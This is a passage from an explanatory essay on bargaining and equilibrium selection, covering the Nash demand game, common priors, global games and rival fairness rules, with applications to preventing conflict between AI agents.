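The beliefs were also unsupported if the negotiators knew only the payoffs and each other's rationality, because these facts are compatible with any demand from 0 to 100. If the negotiators had more evidence, it is harder to say. For example, buyers in one town might always have demanded 60 and sellers 40, while in another town it was the reverse. When a buyer from the first town meets a seller from the second, each has a lifetime of evidence that people in the other's position settle for 40. This evidence justifies a lot of confidence, and it misleads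 them only because the other person comes from a different town.

The two copies of GPT-3.5 trained on different driving rules failed in much the same way. Two populations of agents could also fail this way if their developers trained them separately until each population settled into an equilibrium that seemed fair.

Complete certainty is still hard to justify, because the buyer and the seller could each have considered that the other might come from a town with a different custom. A probability of 0.95 would have been easier to defend, but it would have led to the same demands and the same clash, so correcting their overconfidence would not have prevented the failure. Learning more about the game would not have prevented it either, since neither negotiator was wrong about the rules or the payoffs.

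The outcome alone doesn't show whether the players were overconfident. According to the encyclopedia, a player may remain uncertain about what the others had expected even after all choices are known. Someone who sees two demands of 60 cannot tell whether the players were certain or were taking a reasonable gamble.

### Correlated equilibrium

In the second case, the correlated equilibrium from the previous section, nobody is overconfident. A mediator privately tells each negotiator what to demand. A negotiator who is told to demand 60 holds the same 0.8 and 0.2 conjecture as before, but now the conjecture is fully justified.

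If the negotiators played this game 100 times, Player 1 would hear 60 about 50 times. Player 2 would hear 40 in about 40 of those games and 60 in the other 10 or so. Player 1's belief that there is a one-in-five chance that Player 2 also heard 60 matches these long-run frequencies exactly. The belief isn't false when Player 2 does hear 60, because giving something a one-in-five chance allows for it to happen. The negotiators still get nothing in one game out of ten.

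Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's action carries no information about another's. In 1987, Aumann showed that the distribution of players' actions is a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior about everything relevant, including what each of them will do, and are rational, meaning that each maximises expected payoff given whatever they learn. This is because, under these conditions, no player who learns their own action can gain by switching to another.

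This limits how often rational players with a common prior can clash. Suppose they only ever demand 40 or 60, and let x be the probability that both demand 60. A player who demands 60 must think the other is at least twice as likely to demand 40 as 60, so (60, 40) and (40, 60) must each have a probability of at least 2x. The three probabilities add up to at least 5x, which cannot be more than 1, so x is at most 20%. Without a common prior there is no such limit, and both players may demand 60 with certainty.

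The limit is much weaker for more extreme demands. If the players demand only 10 or 90, a player will risk demanding 90 as long as the other has at least a one-in-nine chance of demanding 10. By the same reasoning, the probability of a clash can be as high as 80%.

A different mediator could also have made both negotiators better off. With the original odds, each expects 44 units. If the mediator instead tossed a fair coin to choose between (60, 40) and (40, 60), they would never clash and each would expect 50. Following the mediator would again be an equilibrium. The negotiators' rationality and common prior ensure that they are in some correlated equilibrium but do not determine which one, so this is an equilibrium selection failure without any misperception.

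### Mixed equilibria of the demand game

Under the mediator's odds, each negotiator could know something that the other did not. In the third case, there are no signals, and each negotiator knows the other's full strategy. This is the mixed equilibrium from the previous section, in which each independently demands 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, so both demand 60 in one game out of nine on average.

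Other pairs of demands work in the same way. If the lower demand is a share a of the whole sum, the higher demand is 1 − a. K is the probability that a player chooses the lower demand. The lower demand always succeeds and yields a. The higher demand succeeds only against the lower one, so it yields K(1 − a) on average. A player will randomise only if these are equal, so K = a/(1 − a). The probability that both players choose the higher demand is (1 − K)². The table shows the results for a sum of 100 units.

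| Possible demands | Probability of the lower demand | Chance that both get nothing | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | 9/11 | 3% | 45 |
| 40 and 60 | 2/3 | 11% | 40 |
| 30 and 70 | 3/7 | 33% | 30 |
| 20 and 80 | 1/4 | 56% | 20 |
| 10 and 90 | 1/9 | 79% | 10 |

Each player expects exactly what they would get by always making the lower demand. In the equilibrium with demands of 40 and 60, the players together expect 80 of the 100 units, so an even split would give both of them more. About 11 units are lost because the demands are sometimes incompatible, and about 9 because both players sometimes demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed.

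Malueg (2010), in *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game*, showed that there is a huge variety of these equilibria, including ones with more than two demands. The key condition is that the players' sets of possible demands be balanced, meaning that each demand in one player's set can be paired with a demand in the other's to total exactly 100. Malueg wanted partly to explain the disagreements that researchers observe in experiments, which do not resemble the pure equilibrium in which both players demand everything. Earlier work had described those disagreements as failures to coordinate on a pure equilibrium, but in a mixed equilibrium they arise as a normal part of play.

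Connell and Rasmusen study equilibria in which players choose from an interval of demands. In one, each player demands 40 with probability 2/3 and otherwise picks a demand between 40 and 60, with higher demands more likely than lower ones. Each still expects 40 units, but the demands are incompatible only about 7% of the time, because many of the demands above 40 are below 60.

They also change the rule for demands that add up to less than the whole. Under the rule they prefer, the players divide everything in proportion to their demands, so two demands of 40 give each player half. With possible demands of 40 and 60, each player now demands 40 with probability 0.8. The chance of a clash falls to 4%, and each player expects 48. The only remaining waste comes from demanding too much. For equilibria over an interval, Connell and Rasmusen find that a 50–50 split is typically the most common outcome,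 alongside a range of other divisions and an occasional breakdown. They consider this pattern consistent with real-world behaviour.

A player who is indifferent between demanding 40 and demanding 60 has no reason to choose them with exactly the right probabilities. If we instead read the probabilities as each player's beliefs about what the other will demand, demanding 60 is still rational, but clashes need not happen in one game out of nine. If players demanded 60 much more often than one time in three, anyone who saw enough games would have evidence against those beliefs. So the claim that nobody is mistaken is most secure when players' demands follow the stated probabilities.

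The three cases compare as follows.

| | Chance that both demand 60 | Are the beliefs false in the event? | Are they unsupported? | Would facts about the game correct them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain that the other will yield | 100% | Yes | Yes, if the certainty is complete | No |
| Correlated equilibrium | 10% | No | No | No |
| Mixed equilibrium | 11% | No | No | No |

So the modest version of the claim is also false, because players can clash even when neither has a belief that is mistaken in any of the three senses. They would not have clashed if one had known what the other was about to demand, but not knowing something is different from being wrong about it.

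### The dispute over the common prior

The first case is less clear than the other two because the players do not have a common prior. If they did, and if two demands of 60 had any chance, a player about to demand 60 would give some probability to the other doing the same, so they could not both be certain and wrong. Whether we should blame their reasoning therefore depends on whether rational players must have a common prior.

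Fearon adopts the Harsanyi doctrine, which holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. He treats it as part of a strict but standard definition of rationality and applies it to military planning. Because war is complicated, analysts in two countries may study the same weapons and tactics and disagree about who would win. Fearon finds this entirely plausible but classifies it as bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to cope with a complex problem. By this standard, if the negotiators have the same information but different beliefs, at least one of them has reasoned imperfectly.

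The negotiators' beliefs are odd because a bookmaker who knew both conjectures could profit from them. Suppose the bookmaker offers each negotiator, for 0.99 units, a ticket that pays 1 unit if the other demands 40. Each is certain that the ticket will pay out and gladly buys it. The tickets do not affect what either should demand, so both demand 60 and the bookmaker keeps 1.98 units. The bookmaker could not profit this way from the mediator's players. A player who has heard 60 would pay at most 0.8 units for a ticket, which is exactly what it is worth on average. When players share a common prior, the bookmaker needs better information than they have to profit from their beliefs.

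One can object that the bookmaker exploits the pair, while rationality is a property of each person. Neither negotiator accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose. The usual requirements of rationality concern how a person's beliefs fit together and how they change with evidence, and two people can meet them while starting with different beliefs. This gives force to Morris's question of why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities.

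Another question is what the prior describes. Game theorists distinguish an *ex ante* stage, before anyone has made a decision, from an *ex interim* stage, when players have decided but do not know what the others chose. A common prior is easy to understand if there was a real *ex ante* stage, such as the moment before the mediator drew a pair of demands. But two strangers who sit down to negotiate may never have been at such a stage together. They arrive with different beliefs, and it is unclear why those beliefs should be consistent with a common prior.

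A defender can reply that the players need not ever have actually shared a prior. The assumption requires only that their present beliefs fit together as if they had, which rules out the sort of profit that the bookmaker made. This makes the assumption intelligible but does not show that a rational person must satisfy it. Neither negotiator can check whether their beliefs fit together without knowing what the other believes.

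The common prior assumption seems more reasonable for people with a long shared record to learn from than for strangers who meet once. We do not need to settle the dispute to answer the main question. If rationality requires a common prior, the two negotiators who were certain misperceived their situation, but the players in the correlated and mixed equilibria did not. If rationality does not require one, rational players can clash in more ways.

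### Where these failures fit among the causes of conflict

Fearon identifies three ways in which rational states could fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war:

- They have private information about their strength or their willingness to fight, together with incentives to misrepresent it. A weak state may want to appear strong in order to get a better deal, so its statements are hard to believe.
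- They cannot commit to a deal because at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it.
- The issue is indivisible, and none of its few possible resolutions is better than war for both sides.

Fearon considers indivisibility a logically possible but less convincing explanation for war, because states can usually make side payments, link several issues or take turns. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince should take the Spanish throne. Alternating between the candidates would have made the issue divisible in principle, but political obstacles prevented this. Fearon concludes that private information and commitment problems are in effect the only two ways to explain war between rational, unitary states.

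The mixed equilibrium of the demand game does not fit any of Fearon's three explanations for war. Everyone knows the payoffs, compatible demands are carried out automatically, and the units are divisible. Counting each player's knowledge of what they are about to demand as private information would stretch the term. Fearon means information that affects what war would be worth, such as the quality of an army, whereas the demand a player happens to pick in a mixed equilibrium does not affect what an agreement or a disagreement is worth to anyone.

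A better defence of Fearon's list is that his states can talk to each other, while our negotiators each make one demand in silence. He asks what prevents states from using diplomacy to find a deal, but the demand game doesn't allow diplomacy. If talk always allowed rational players to settle on one division, the failure would be a product of the game's rules; otherwise, the list would need another entry. Another entry would fit Fearon's question, since he asks why states might fail either to locate an outcome in the bargaining range or to agree on it.

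A more recent classification concerns conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level or greater abilities. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) look for the conditions under which technical research could prevent such conflict. They argue in the introduction, published on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, that AGIs will avoid conflict by default unless at least one of two conditions holds. "Conflict isn't Costly" holds when there is no outcome that all of the AGIs would prefer over conflict. "Capabilities aren't Sufficient" holds when AGIs that are capable enough to engage in a conflict that is costly for them are not capable enough to avoid it.

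Two demands of 60 leave both players worse off than any exact division that gives each of them something. By elimination, the mixed equilibrium belongs under "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", but it is not obvious which capability the players lack. They reason perfectly, and they know the game and each other's strategies. Either of them could even rule out a clash by demanding 40, without lowering their own expected payoff. But they cannot jointly settle on one division, because they have no shared signal or procedure for doing so. The classification covers this case only if "capability" includes such a procedure, rather than just intelligence or knowledge. We should not expect the problem to disappear merely because the players become smarter.

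### Is this just a matter of not knowing the other player?

When players do have private information about the game, they also face what some AI researchers call the prior selection problem. Agents from different developers may start with different priors about each other's private information. Many priors may be reasonable, especially for an agent whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network, but a mismatch between them can be disastrous.

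For example, suppose one agent threatens to destroy 50 units of a target's resources unless the target hands over 20. The target does not know whether the threatener is committed to carrying this out. It loses 20 if it gives in, and 50 if it refuses and the commitment is real, so it should give in only if the probability of a real commitment is above 40%. Suppose the target puts this probability at 20%, but the threatener believes that the target puts it at 60%. The threatener expects the target to give in and so makes the commitment. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which leaves both worse off. If the two had assigned the same probability, and each had known this, the threatener would have predicted the target's response correctly and would not have committed to a threat that would fail.

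This failure does involve a misperception, because the threatener is wrong about what the target believes. The developers could try to prevent it by agreeing in advance how their agents should form beliefs from shared evidence. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not be enough, because the target would want to understate the chance that the threat was real.

One objection to this division is that the equilibrium selection problem and the prior selection problem are both cases of a simpler problem, which is not knowing the other player. The best action depends heavily on who the other player is, and an agent that gets this wrong can do arbitrarily badly. An agent with an accurate probability distribution over its possible partners could just choose the best response. On this view, talk of priors and equilibria adds little and may encourage solutions that work only for perfectly rational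 agents. The objection also includes a reason both players usually cannot have such a distribution. A's beliefs about B would have to include B's beliefs about A, which include A's beliefs about B, and so on, until A had beliefs about A's own beliefs.

Game theorists usually avoid the regress by giving the players a common set of possible worlds, each of which specifies both the facts and what every player believes. Nested beliefs are then well defined, even if the players assign different probabilities to the worlds. But someone still has to choose the probabilities, and if the analysis relies on a common prior, choosing it is the prior selection problem again. The formal treatment is useful partly because it shows that the problem remains even for ideal Bayesian agents, who always update their beliefs correctly.

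A second reply is that developers can coordinate before deployment so that their agents know who their partners are. If the developers cannot coordinate on everything, they can at least agree on how the agents should bargain when the stakes are highest. Such coordination complements building agents that cope well with unfamiliar partners, and which is easier will depend on the situation.

Strategic uncertainty is a form of ignorance about the other player, as the objection says, but the mixed equilibrium shows why that description is too coarse. In that equilibrium, each negotiator knows the other's payoffs, beliefs and exact strategy, and so has the accurate probability distribution that the objection asks for. But demands of 40 and 60 are equally good responses to that distribution, and a best response can still lead to a clash. The only further fact about the other player that would help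 is which demand they will make.

### Which remedies can work

The label matters because people who call every clash a misperception will naturally look for better information and better reasoning, which help in only some cases.

When players are wrong about the payoffs or about each other's strength, accurate information about the game can help them find deals they had missed, but it is hard to convey when both sides have reasons to mislead. The two negotiators who were certain of each other's behavior would gain nothing from a further description of the game, but evidence about how people like their counterpart behave could help them. The buyer and the seller, for instance, needed to learn that the two towns had different customs. Even then, both might lower their confidence from 100% to 80% and still demand 60.

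In the correlated equilibrium, the players' beliefs need no correction, but the players would do better if each learned what the other had heard, or if they replaced the mediator with one who never recommended 60 to both. In the mixed equilibrium, each player already knows what the other believes, so telling them would change nothing. They need a way to move together to a better equilibrium, such as a coin toss that both can see or a rule for dividing the sum that each knows the other will follow. One could also observe the other's demand before choosing, although the first to demand might then take the larger share.

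## Whether a theory of rationality could single out one equilibrium

Two people who correctly add up the same column of figures will reach the same total without consulting each other. Similarly, if "how much should I demand?" has one correct answer, two perfect reasoners will both find it, and each will know that the other has. They will then expect the same division and make compatible demands.

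So far, a rational player has been one who chooses a best response to some conjecture. Someone who believes in a single correct answer can object that this standard is too weak, because it allows a player in Machina's game, where the lower number wins, to name 7 when 1 is plainly the sensible choice. A complete theory of rationality might also determine which conjectures players should hold. The many equilibria of the demand game would then show only that the current theory is unfinished.

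Nash argued that a theory of rationality would have to prescribe a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew the theory would have a reason to depart from it. Van Damme adds that in a game with several equilibria, the theory would also have to select one. If only one theory can do this, two perfect reasoners can each work out what the other expects, but if several can, the two might follow different theories.

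### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

The most ambitious attempt was Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which proposed criteria for choosing one equilibrium as the solution of any non-cooperative game. Van Damme traces their theory to three postulates. The theory must give each player a single strategy, no player may have a reason to depart from that strategy, and the theory must apply to every game in the same way. The last postulate means that the solution depends only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the players' names, their history or the labels on their options.

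The theory compares equilibria by payoff dominance, which favours stag in the Stag Hunt, and by risk dominance, which favours hare. For two players with two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' deviation losses. A deviation loss is what a player would lose by leaving an equilibrium while the other stayed. In the original Stag Hunt, a hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, losing 1, and a hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 2, losing 2. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant.

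The same losses explain why a hunter should hunt stag only if he is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too. Hunting stag pays 1 more than hunting hare if the other hunts stag, and 2 less if the other hunts hare.

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten described a process by which players who are unsure between two equilibria could come to expect the same one. In the Stag Hunt, Player 1 assigns some probability z to Player 2 hunting stag, and hunts stag if z is above 2/3. Player 2 does not know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so Player 2 expects Player 1 to hunt stag with probability 1/3. Player 1 forms the same expectation about Player 2. Given these expectations, stag is worth 4/3 and hare 7/3, so both plan to hunt hare. The "tracing procedure" then gradually replaces the players' initial expectations with their actual plans, and lets them change their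 plans along the way. Neither player changes plans in this case, because hare is also the best response to hare, so the procedure ends at the hare equilibrium.

The argument relies heavily on treating every value of z as equally likely. This is a natural assumption for someone who knows nothing about z, but a player could start from a different distribution without contradicting themselves. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, call selection rules of this kind somewhat ad hoc. In games with more than two actions per player, risk dominance can also form a cycle, in which one equilibrium dominates a second, the second dominates a third, and the third dominates the first.

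When payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, so their solution to the Stag Hunt is for both players to hunt stag. They had doubts about this, and acknowledged in a postscript that even players who can talk freely may not reach the better equilibrium unless their idea of rationality already includes payoff dominance. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90% sure that the other person will accept. They believe that many people would hesitate even after talking to each other.

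In 1995, Harsanyi proposed a theory that ignored payoff dominance and selected the least risky equilibrium. If one hunter follows his 1988 theory with Selten and the other follows the 1995 theory, the first hunts stag alone and gets nothing. Harsanyi may have corrected a mistake, but it is hard to say what fact about rationality he and Selten had missed during years of work on the first version.

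Payoff dominance cannot single out one exact division of 100 units, since any change that benefits one negotiator hurts the other. Risk dominance can, by comparing the products of what the two players would each lose by deviating alone. Suppose the negotiators each name a division and receive it only if they name the same one. With a 60–40 division, one player would lose 60 by deviating and the other would lose 40, so the product is 2,400. An even split has the largest product, 2,500, so Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects it. This agrees with an earlier result of Nash's but does not independently support it, because Harsanyi and Selten wanted risk dominance to reproduce that result.

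### Nash's smoothing of the demand game

Nash discussed the problem of choosing between equilibria in his 1953 article. In the demand game, a player's payoff drops suddenly to zero when the demands total more than the 100 available. Nash "smoothed" the game by making this drop less abrupt. Demands that total 100 or less still always succeed, but demands that total more succeed with a probability h, which falls quickly towards zero as the total rises. If the players demand x and y, their expected payoffs are xh and yh.

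Suppose Player 1 demands x. Each extra unit demanded would add 1 to the payoff if the demands succeed, but it would also lower the chance of success by some fraction r, a loss of rx. At Player 1's best demand, the gain and the loss are equal, so rx = 1 and x = 1/r. The chance of success depends on the total demanded, so r is the same for both players. Player 2's best demand y is therefore also 1/r, and x must equal y. This makes a 60–40 division unstable in the smoothed game. If the risk is just high enough to stop the player with 60 from asking for more, the player with 40 has less to lose and will ask for more.

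*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) analyses one smoothing function in detail. Under its formulas, each player demands 55 when smoothing is moderate, and the demands succeed 91% of the time. With less smoothing, each demands 51, and the demands succeed 98% of the time. As the smoothing disappears, each player's demand approaches 50.

The argument also covers problems in which one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss. The pair of demands that maximizes x × y × h is an equilibrium of the smoothed game. If y is held fixed, no other x gives a larger xh, because y is only a constant factor, and the same reasoning applies to y if x is held fixed. As the smoothing disappears, h approaches 1 for available payoffs and 0 for unavailable ones, so the equilibrium approaches the available pair with the largest product xy. If disagreement gives the players nonzero payoffs,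 x and y stand for their gains over those payoffs. The limiting pair is the Nash bargaining solution, which Nash had already derived from axioms in 1950.

The mathematicians R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whom Duman and Trockel quote, called the argument ingenious and mathematically sound but could not see why it was relevant. Our negotiators know exactly which demands are compatible, so it is unclear why they should act like players in a game where this is uncertain.

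Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, offers a more natural source of uncertainty. A buyer who values an item at 100 and a seller who values it at nothing submit prices through an intermediary, who makes small random errors in reporting them. If the errors are uniformly distributed between -5 and 5, then in the only equilibrium where the two ever trade, the seller asks for about 46 and the buyer offers about 54, so each leaves a margin for error. Both prices approach 50 as the errors shrink. In the other equilibria, the seller asks for so much and the buyer offers so little that neither can gain by changing their price alone. So the errors select an even split only if the players already expect a chance of trading.

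### Small uncertainty about the other player's demand

Nash's players are unsure which demands are compatible, whereas our negotiators are unsure what the other will demand. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2018) study this second kind of uncertainty. In their model, each player treats the other's demand as its actual value plus random noise, and chooses the best demand under that belief. If both players are equally uncertain, the division that remains as the noise shrinks towards zero is the Nash solution, which here is an even split. If one player is less uncertain, that player gets the larger share.

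A player who is less sure of the other's demand has to leave a wider margin to avoid a clash, and the other player can claim the amount left over. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, an earlier working paper by Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), gives an example in which both players' noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times as large for one player as for the other. As the noise disappears, the less uncertain player's share approaches the whole sum.

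The working paper also shows that every exact division can result from some pattern of vanishing uncertainty, and that no division results from every pattern. For a 60–40 division, it is enough that the player who gets 40 expects slightly higher demands than the other player does, even if this difference also shrinks to zero. So a little uncertainty selects a division only once we specify whose uncertainty it is and what form it takes, and the payoffs do not determine either.

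The model also assumes a good deal of coordination. Each player's belief is centred close to what the other really demands, so the model excludes two negotiators who each expect the other to demand 40 and face a demand of 60. Andersson and colleagues ask which outcomes could arise among players who are already only slightly unsure of each other, not what players should believe, so the assumption is reasonable for their purpose. But it cannot explain how the players' beliefs came to be nearly correct.

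### Global games

In 1993, Carlsson and van Damme showed that small private errors about the payoffs can eliminate all but one way of playing a game. They called their models global games because players have to think about a range of possible games, not just the one they are probably in.

Van Damme's example is a Stag Hunt in which the value of hunting hare varies. A hunter who hunts hare gets x if the other also hunts hare and x + 1 if the other hunts stag. Two stag hunters still get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. When x is 2, this is the original game. Whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag is better if x is below 0, and hunting hare is better if x is above 3. Between 0 and 3, both equilibria exist.

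Suppose x could be anything from −1 to 4, and each hunter sees it with a tiny private error. A hunter whose estimate exceeds 3 by more than the largest possible error hunts hare. If a hunter's estimate is right at the edge of this region, the other's is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least an even chance that the other will hunt hare. With an even chance, stag is worth 2 and hare about 3.5, and a smaller chance of the other hunting stag makes stag a worse choice. Both will therefore hunt hare at slightly lower estimates too, which makes hare the better choice at estimates lower still.

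This continues until stag and hare are equally good for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. For that hunter, stag is worth 2 and hare is worth x + 1/2, so the process stops at x = 1.5. The same reasoning, starting from the other end, where x is below 0, shows that both hunters choose stag at every estimate up to 1.5. Only the risk-dominant way of playing survives, so both hunt hare when x is 2.

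The conclusion holds however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero. With full information, x = 2 is common knowledge, and each hunter can hunt stag because he expects the other to. With tiny errors, a hunter whose estimate is 2 knows that x and the other's estimate are both close to 2. But the other might think that the first hunter might think, and so on for enough steps, that x is above 3. This lack of common knowledge removes the stag equilibrium, which both hunters would have preferred. They no longer risk choosing differently, but each ends up with about 2 instead of 4.

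Global games do not apply directly to our negotiators because they have no such errors. One could reply that nobody in the real world has perfect common knowledge, so the case with errors is the one that matters. We would still need to know that the result does not depend on which small errors we assume.

### Different perturbations select different equilibria

Van Damme and Carlsson show that the result depends on the kind of uncertainty the players face. Imagine two hunters who each get 1 from a joint stag hunt, nothing from hunting stag alone, and 0.9 from hunting hare. If they have private estimates of a common hare value, as in a global game, both hunt hare, because each switches to hare once the estimate exceeds 0.5. Suppose instead that each independently has a 5% chance of coming across a hare worth more than a share of the stag. If one hunts stag unless such a hare turns up, the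 other expects 0.95 from hunting stag, which is more than the certain 0.9 from an ordinary hare. Hunting stag unless such a hare turns up is therefore an equilibrium again, and so is always hunting hare.

Theories of equilibrium selection also disagree about larger groups. Suppose the stag hunt succeeds only if everybody joins, in which case each hunter gets 1. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four theories that select between "everybody hunts stag" and "everybody hunts hare". The table applies their formulas to this case and shows how valuable hare can be before each theory stops selecting stag.

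| Theory | Two hunters | Three hunters | Ten hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of deviation losses (Güth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Private errors about a common value (Carlsson and van Damme) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Resistance to uncertainty about others (Güth and Kalkofen) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The theories agree for two hunters and differ for every larger group. If three hunters can each get 0.35 from hare, the first two theories select stag and the last two select hare. Three hunters who follow different theories could therefore fail to coordinate, even though they would have coordinated if they had all followed the same one.

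The economists Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a more general result in 2007. If the range of possible payoffs is rich enough, then for any rationalizable choice, some arbitrarily small change in a player's beliefs about the payoffs and about other players' beliefs makes it that player's only rationalizable choice. If the negotiators must name whole numbers, one small change makes demanding 60 the only rationalizable choice for Player 1, and another does the same for Player 2. A theorist who favours a particular equilibrium can therefore find a small change that selects it, but needs a separate reason to prefer that change.

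Nash's smoothing has the same weakness. Duman and Trockel show that similar smoothing can select any efficient division in which both players get something. For example, it selects 60–40 if an extra unit of demand reduces Player 2's chance of success 1.5 times as much as Player 1's. A defender of Nash can answer that both demands succeed or fail together, so the players should see the same risk. This reply works if they agree about the probabilities, but requiring them to agree brings back the common prior assumption.

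Changing what happens when demands are incompatible can also lead to a different solution. Anbarci and Boyd (2011), in *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, study a version in which incompatible demands do not always end the game. With some probability, one of the two demands, chosen at random, takes effect instead. The most robust equilibrium of this game is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. This does not refute Nash's result, because it changes the rules rather than adding a small disturbance, but it shows that the solution depends on details of the bargaining procedure.

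### Symmetric players in Battle of the Sexes

Even a theory that everyone accepted could leave players worse off than they need to be. In Battle of the Sexes, Player 1 prefers to meet at A and Player 2 prefers to meet at B. If we swap both the players and the places, we get the same game. A theory that depends only on mathematical structure must therefore give the same solution before and after the swap. It cannot select "both choose A", because the swap would turn this into "both choose B".

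Harsanyi and Selten's theory has to select the mixed equilibrium because it is the only one that the swap leaves unchanged. Each player expects only about 4.1 from it but would get at least 7 in either pure equilibrium. Even when both players follow the theory perfectly, they miscoordinate more than half the time.

Letting both players watch a coin toss would not solve this. They could use heads to mean A and tails to mean B, or the other way round, but these two conventions are also symmetric, so a theory that ignores labels cannot single out either one. The players need something outside the mathematical structure, such as an earlier agreement or a custom.

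This objection does not apply to the demand game, because the even split is an equilibrium that is both symmetric and efficient. If the negotiators could demand only 40 or 60, however, the theory would again have to select a mixed equilibrium, in which their demands might clash.

A theory might take account of what happened before the game. Suppose Player 1 can accept a guaranteed payoff of 8 instead of playing Battle of the Sexes, and turns it down. Choosing B could never give Player 1 more than 7, so Player 2 might infer that Player 1 is aiming for the 10 available at A, and choose A as well. If Player 2 had turned down the 8 instead, the same inference would have led them both to B. Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not allow this inference, because under their postulates the game has the same solution wherever it occurs. Player 2 must therefore treat the refusal as a slip and expect the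 mixed equilibrium.

Van Damme discusses a game of this type and finds that the two approaches are each coherent but incompatible. Learning from past moves seems rational, and so does ignoring options that are no longer available. Two reasoners could therefore disagree about what Player 1's refusal means without either making a logical mistake.

Any theory that selects among equilibria also faces a formal obstacle. Norde and colleagues (1996) prove in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* that only the theory that accepts every Nash equilibrium has all three of these properties: it gives an answer for every game, it tells a person acting alone to get the best available payoff, and it is consistent. Consistency means that if some players commit to their part of a solution, the rest of that solution is still a solution for the others in the smaller game that remains.

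Suppose a theory always selects stag in the Stag Hunt. We can add players to create a larger game whose only equilibrium has the original two hunting hare, so the theory must select that equilibrium. But once the added players commit to their equilibrium strategies, the two hunters face the ordinary Stag Hunt, for which the theory selects stag. A defender could give up consistency by arguing that the larger game is relevant context. This is hard to reconcile with the postulate that only the structure of a game matters, because the two hunters now face exactly the same payoffs as in the ordinary Stag Hunt.

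### Two reasonable rules that clash

A theory limited to bargaining might do better, since it could rely on principles of fair division, but these principles conflict too. Suppose two players divide 100 units, and Player 2 can use at most 50. Each player's payoff is the number of units in their share that they can use, and both get nothing if they disagree.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the payoffs. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, and no other available division gives a larger product, so each player gets 50 with or without the limit on Player 2.

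The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each player could get, which is 100 for Player 1 and 50 for Player 2. It then gives them payoffs in the same two-to-one ratio. Player 1 gets 66.7 and Player 2 gets 33.3, so each receives two-thirds of their best possible payoff.

Each player can give a principled reason for the rule that favours them. Player 2 can point out that the limit rules out only divisions that give Player 2 more than 50, which Nash's rule would not have chosen anyway. One of Nash's axioms is that removing options that would not have been chosen should leave the solution unchanged. Player 1 can reply that a person's best possible outcome is relevant to what they should receive, and that an even split gives Player 2 their best possible outcome while Player 1 gets only half of theirs.

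If Player 1 demands 66.7 and Player 2 demands 50, the demands total 116.7 and both players get nothing. If each instead used the rule that favours the other player, the demands would total 83.3, and 16.7 units would go unclaimed. The players agree about every fact, including the limit. Each could also know that the other accepts efficiency and equal treatment as principles, because the two rules share these principles and differ only on how to treat options that neither rule selects.

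### Bargaining over the rule

The players might try to agree on a rule before making their demands. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this leads to a regress. Any rule favours one side, so choosing one is another bargaining problem. To solve it, the players need a rule for choosing rules, which they may also disagree about. Torges gives this as a reason not to assume that highly capable AI systems will solve such problems on their own.

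In the example, the choice of rule changes each player's share by 16.7 units. Suppose they treat the two proposed divisions as the limits of a new bargaining problem, in which Player 1 can get at most 66.7 and Player 2 at most 50. Nash's rule again gives 50–50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives 57.1 to Player 1 and 42.9 to Player 2. The disagreement is smaller, but demands of 57.1 and 50 still add up to more than 100.

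If the players repeat this procedure, the Kalai–Smorodinsky division moves to 53.3–46.7, then 51.6–48.4, and approaches an even split. So the regress does not always leave players as far apart as they started. But the players would first need to agree on the procedure, and Player 1 might reject it because it leads to Player 2's preferred division. Player 1 also does better if the process stops early.

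Torges considers the reply that sufficiently reasonable agents could deliberate about which axioms are correct, or at least find some that both can accept. This is probably the best hope for a shared theory. People sometimes change their minds about fairness after hearing an argument, and agents who care about finding the right principle may not hold out for the one that benefits them most. The agents also only need to share a rule, which does not have to be uniquely rational. If it is common knowledge that both use Nash's rule, their demands will be compatible, and the same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

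Players can agree more easily when they do not yet know which of them a rule will favour. If each has an even chance of being the one with the 50-unit limit, both rules give each player 50 units on average. Risk-neutral players then have no reason to prefer either rule, and choosing one becomes a pure coordination game. Torges similarly argues that AI developers may agree more easily than their more far-sighted systems would, because the developers know less about who would gain from each arrangement.

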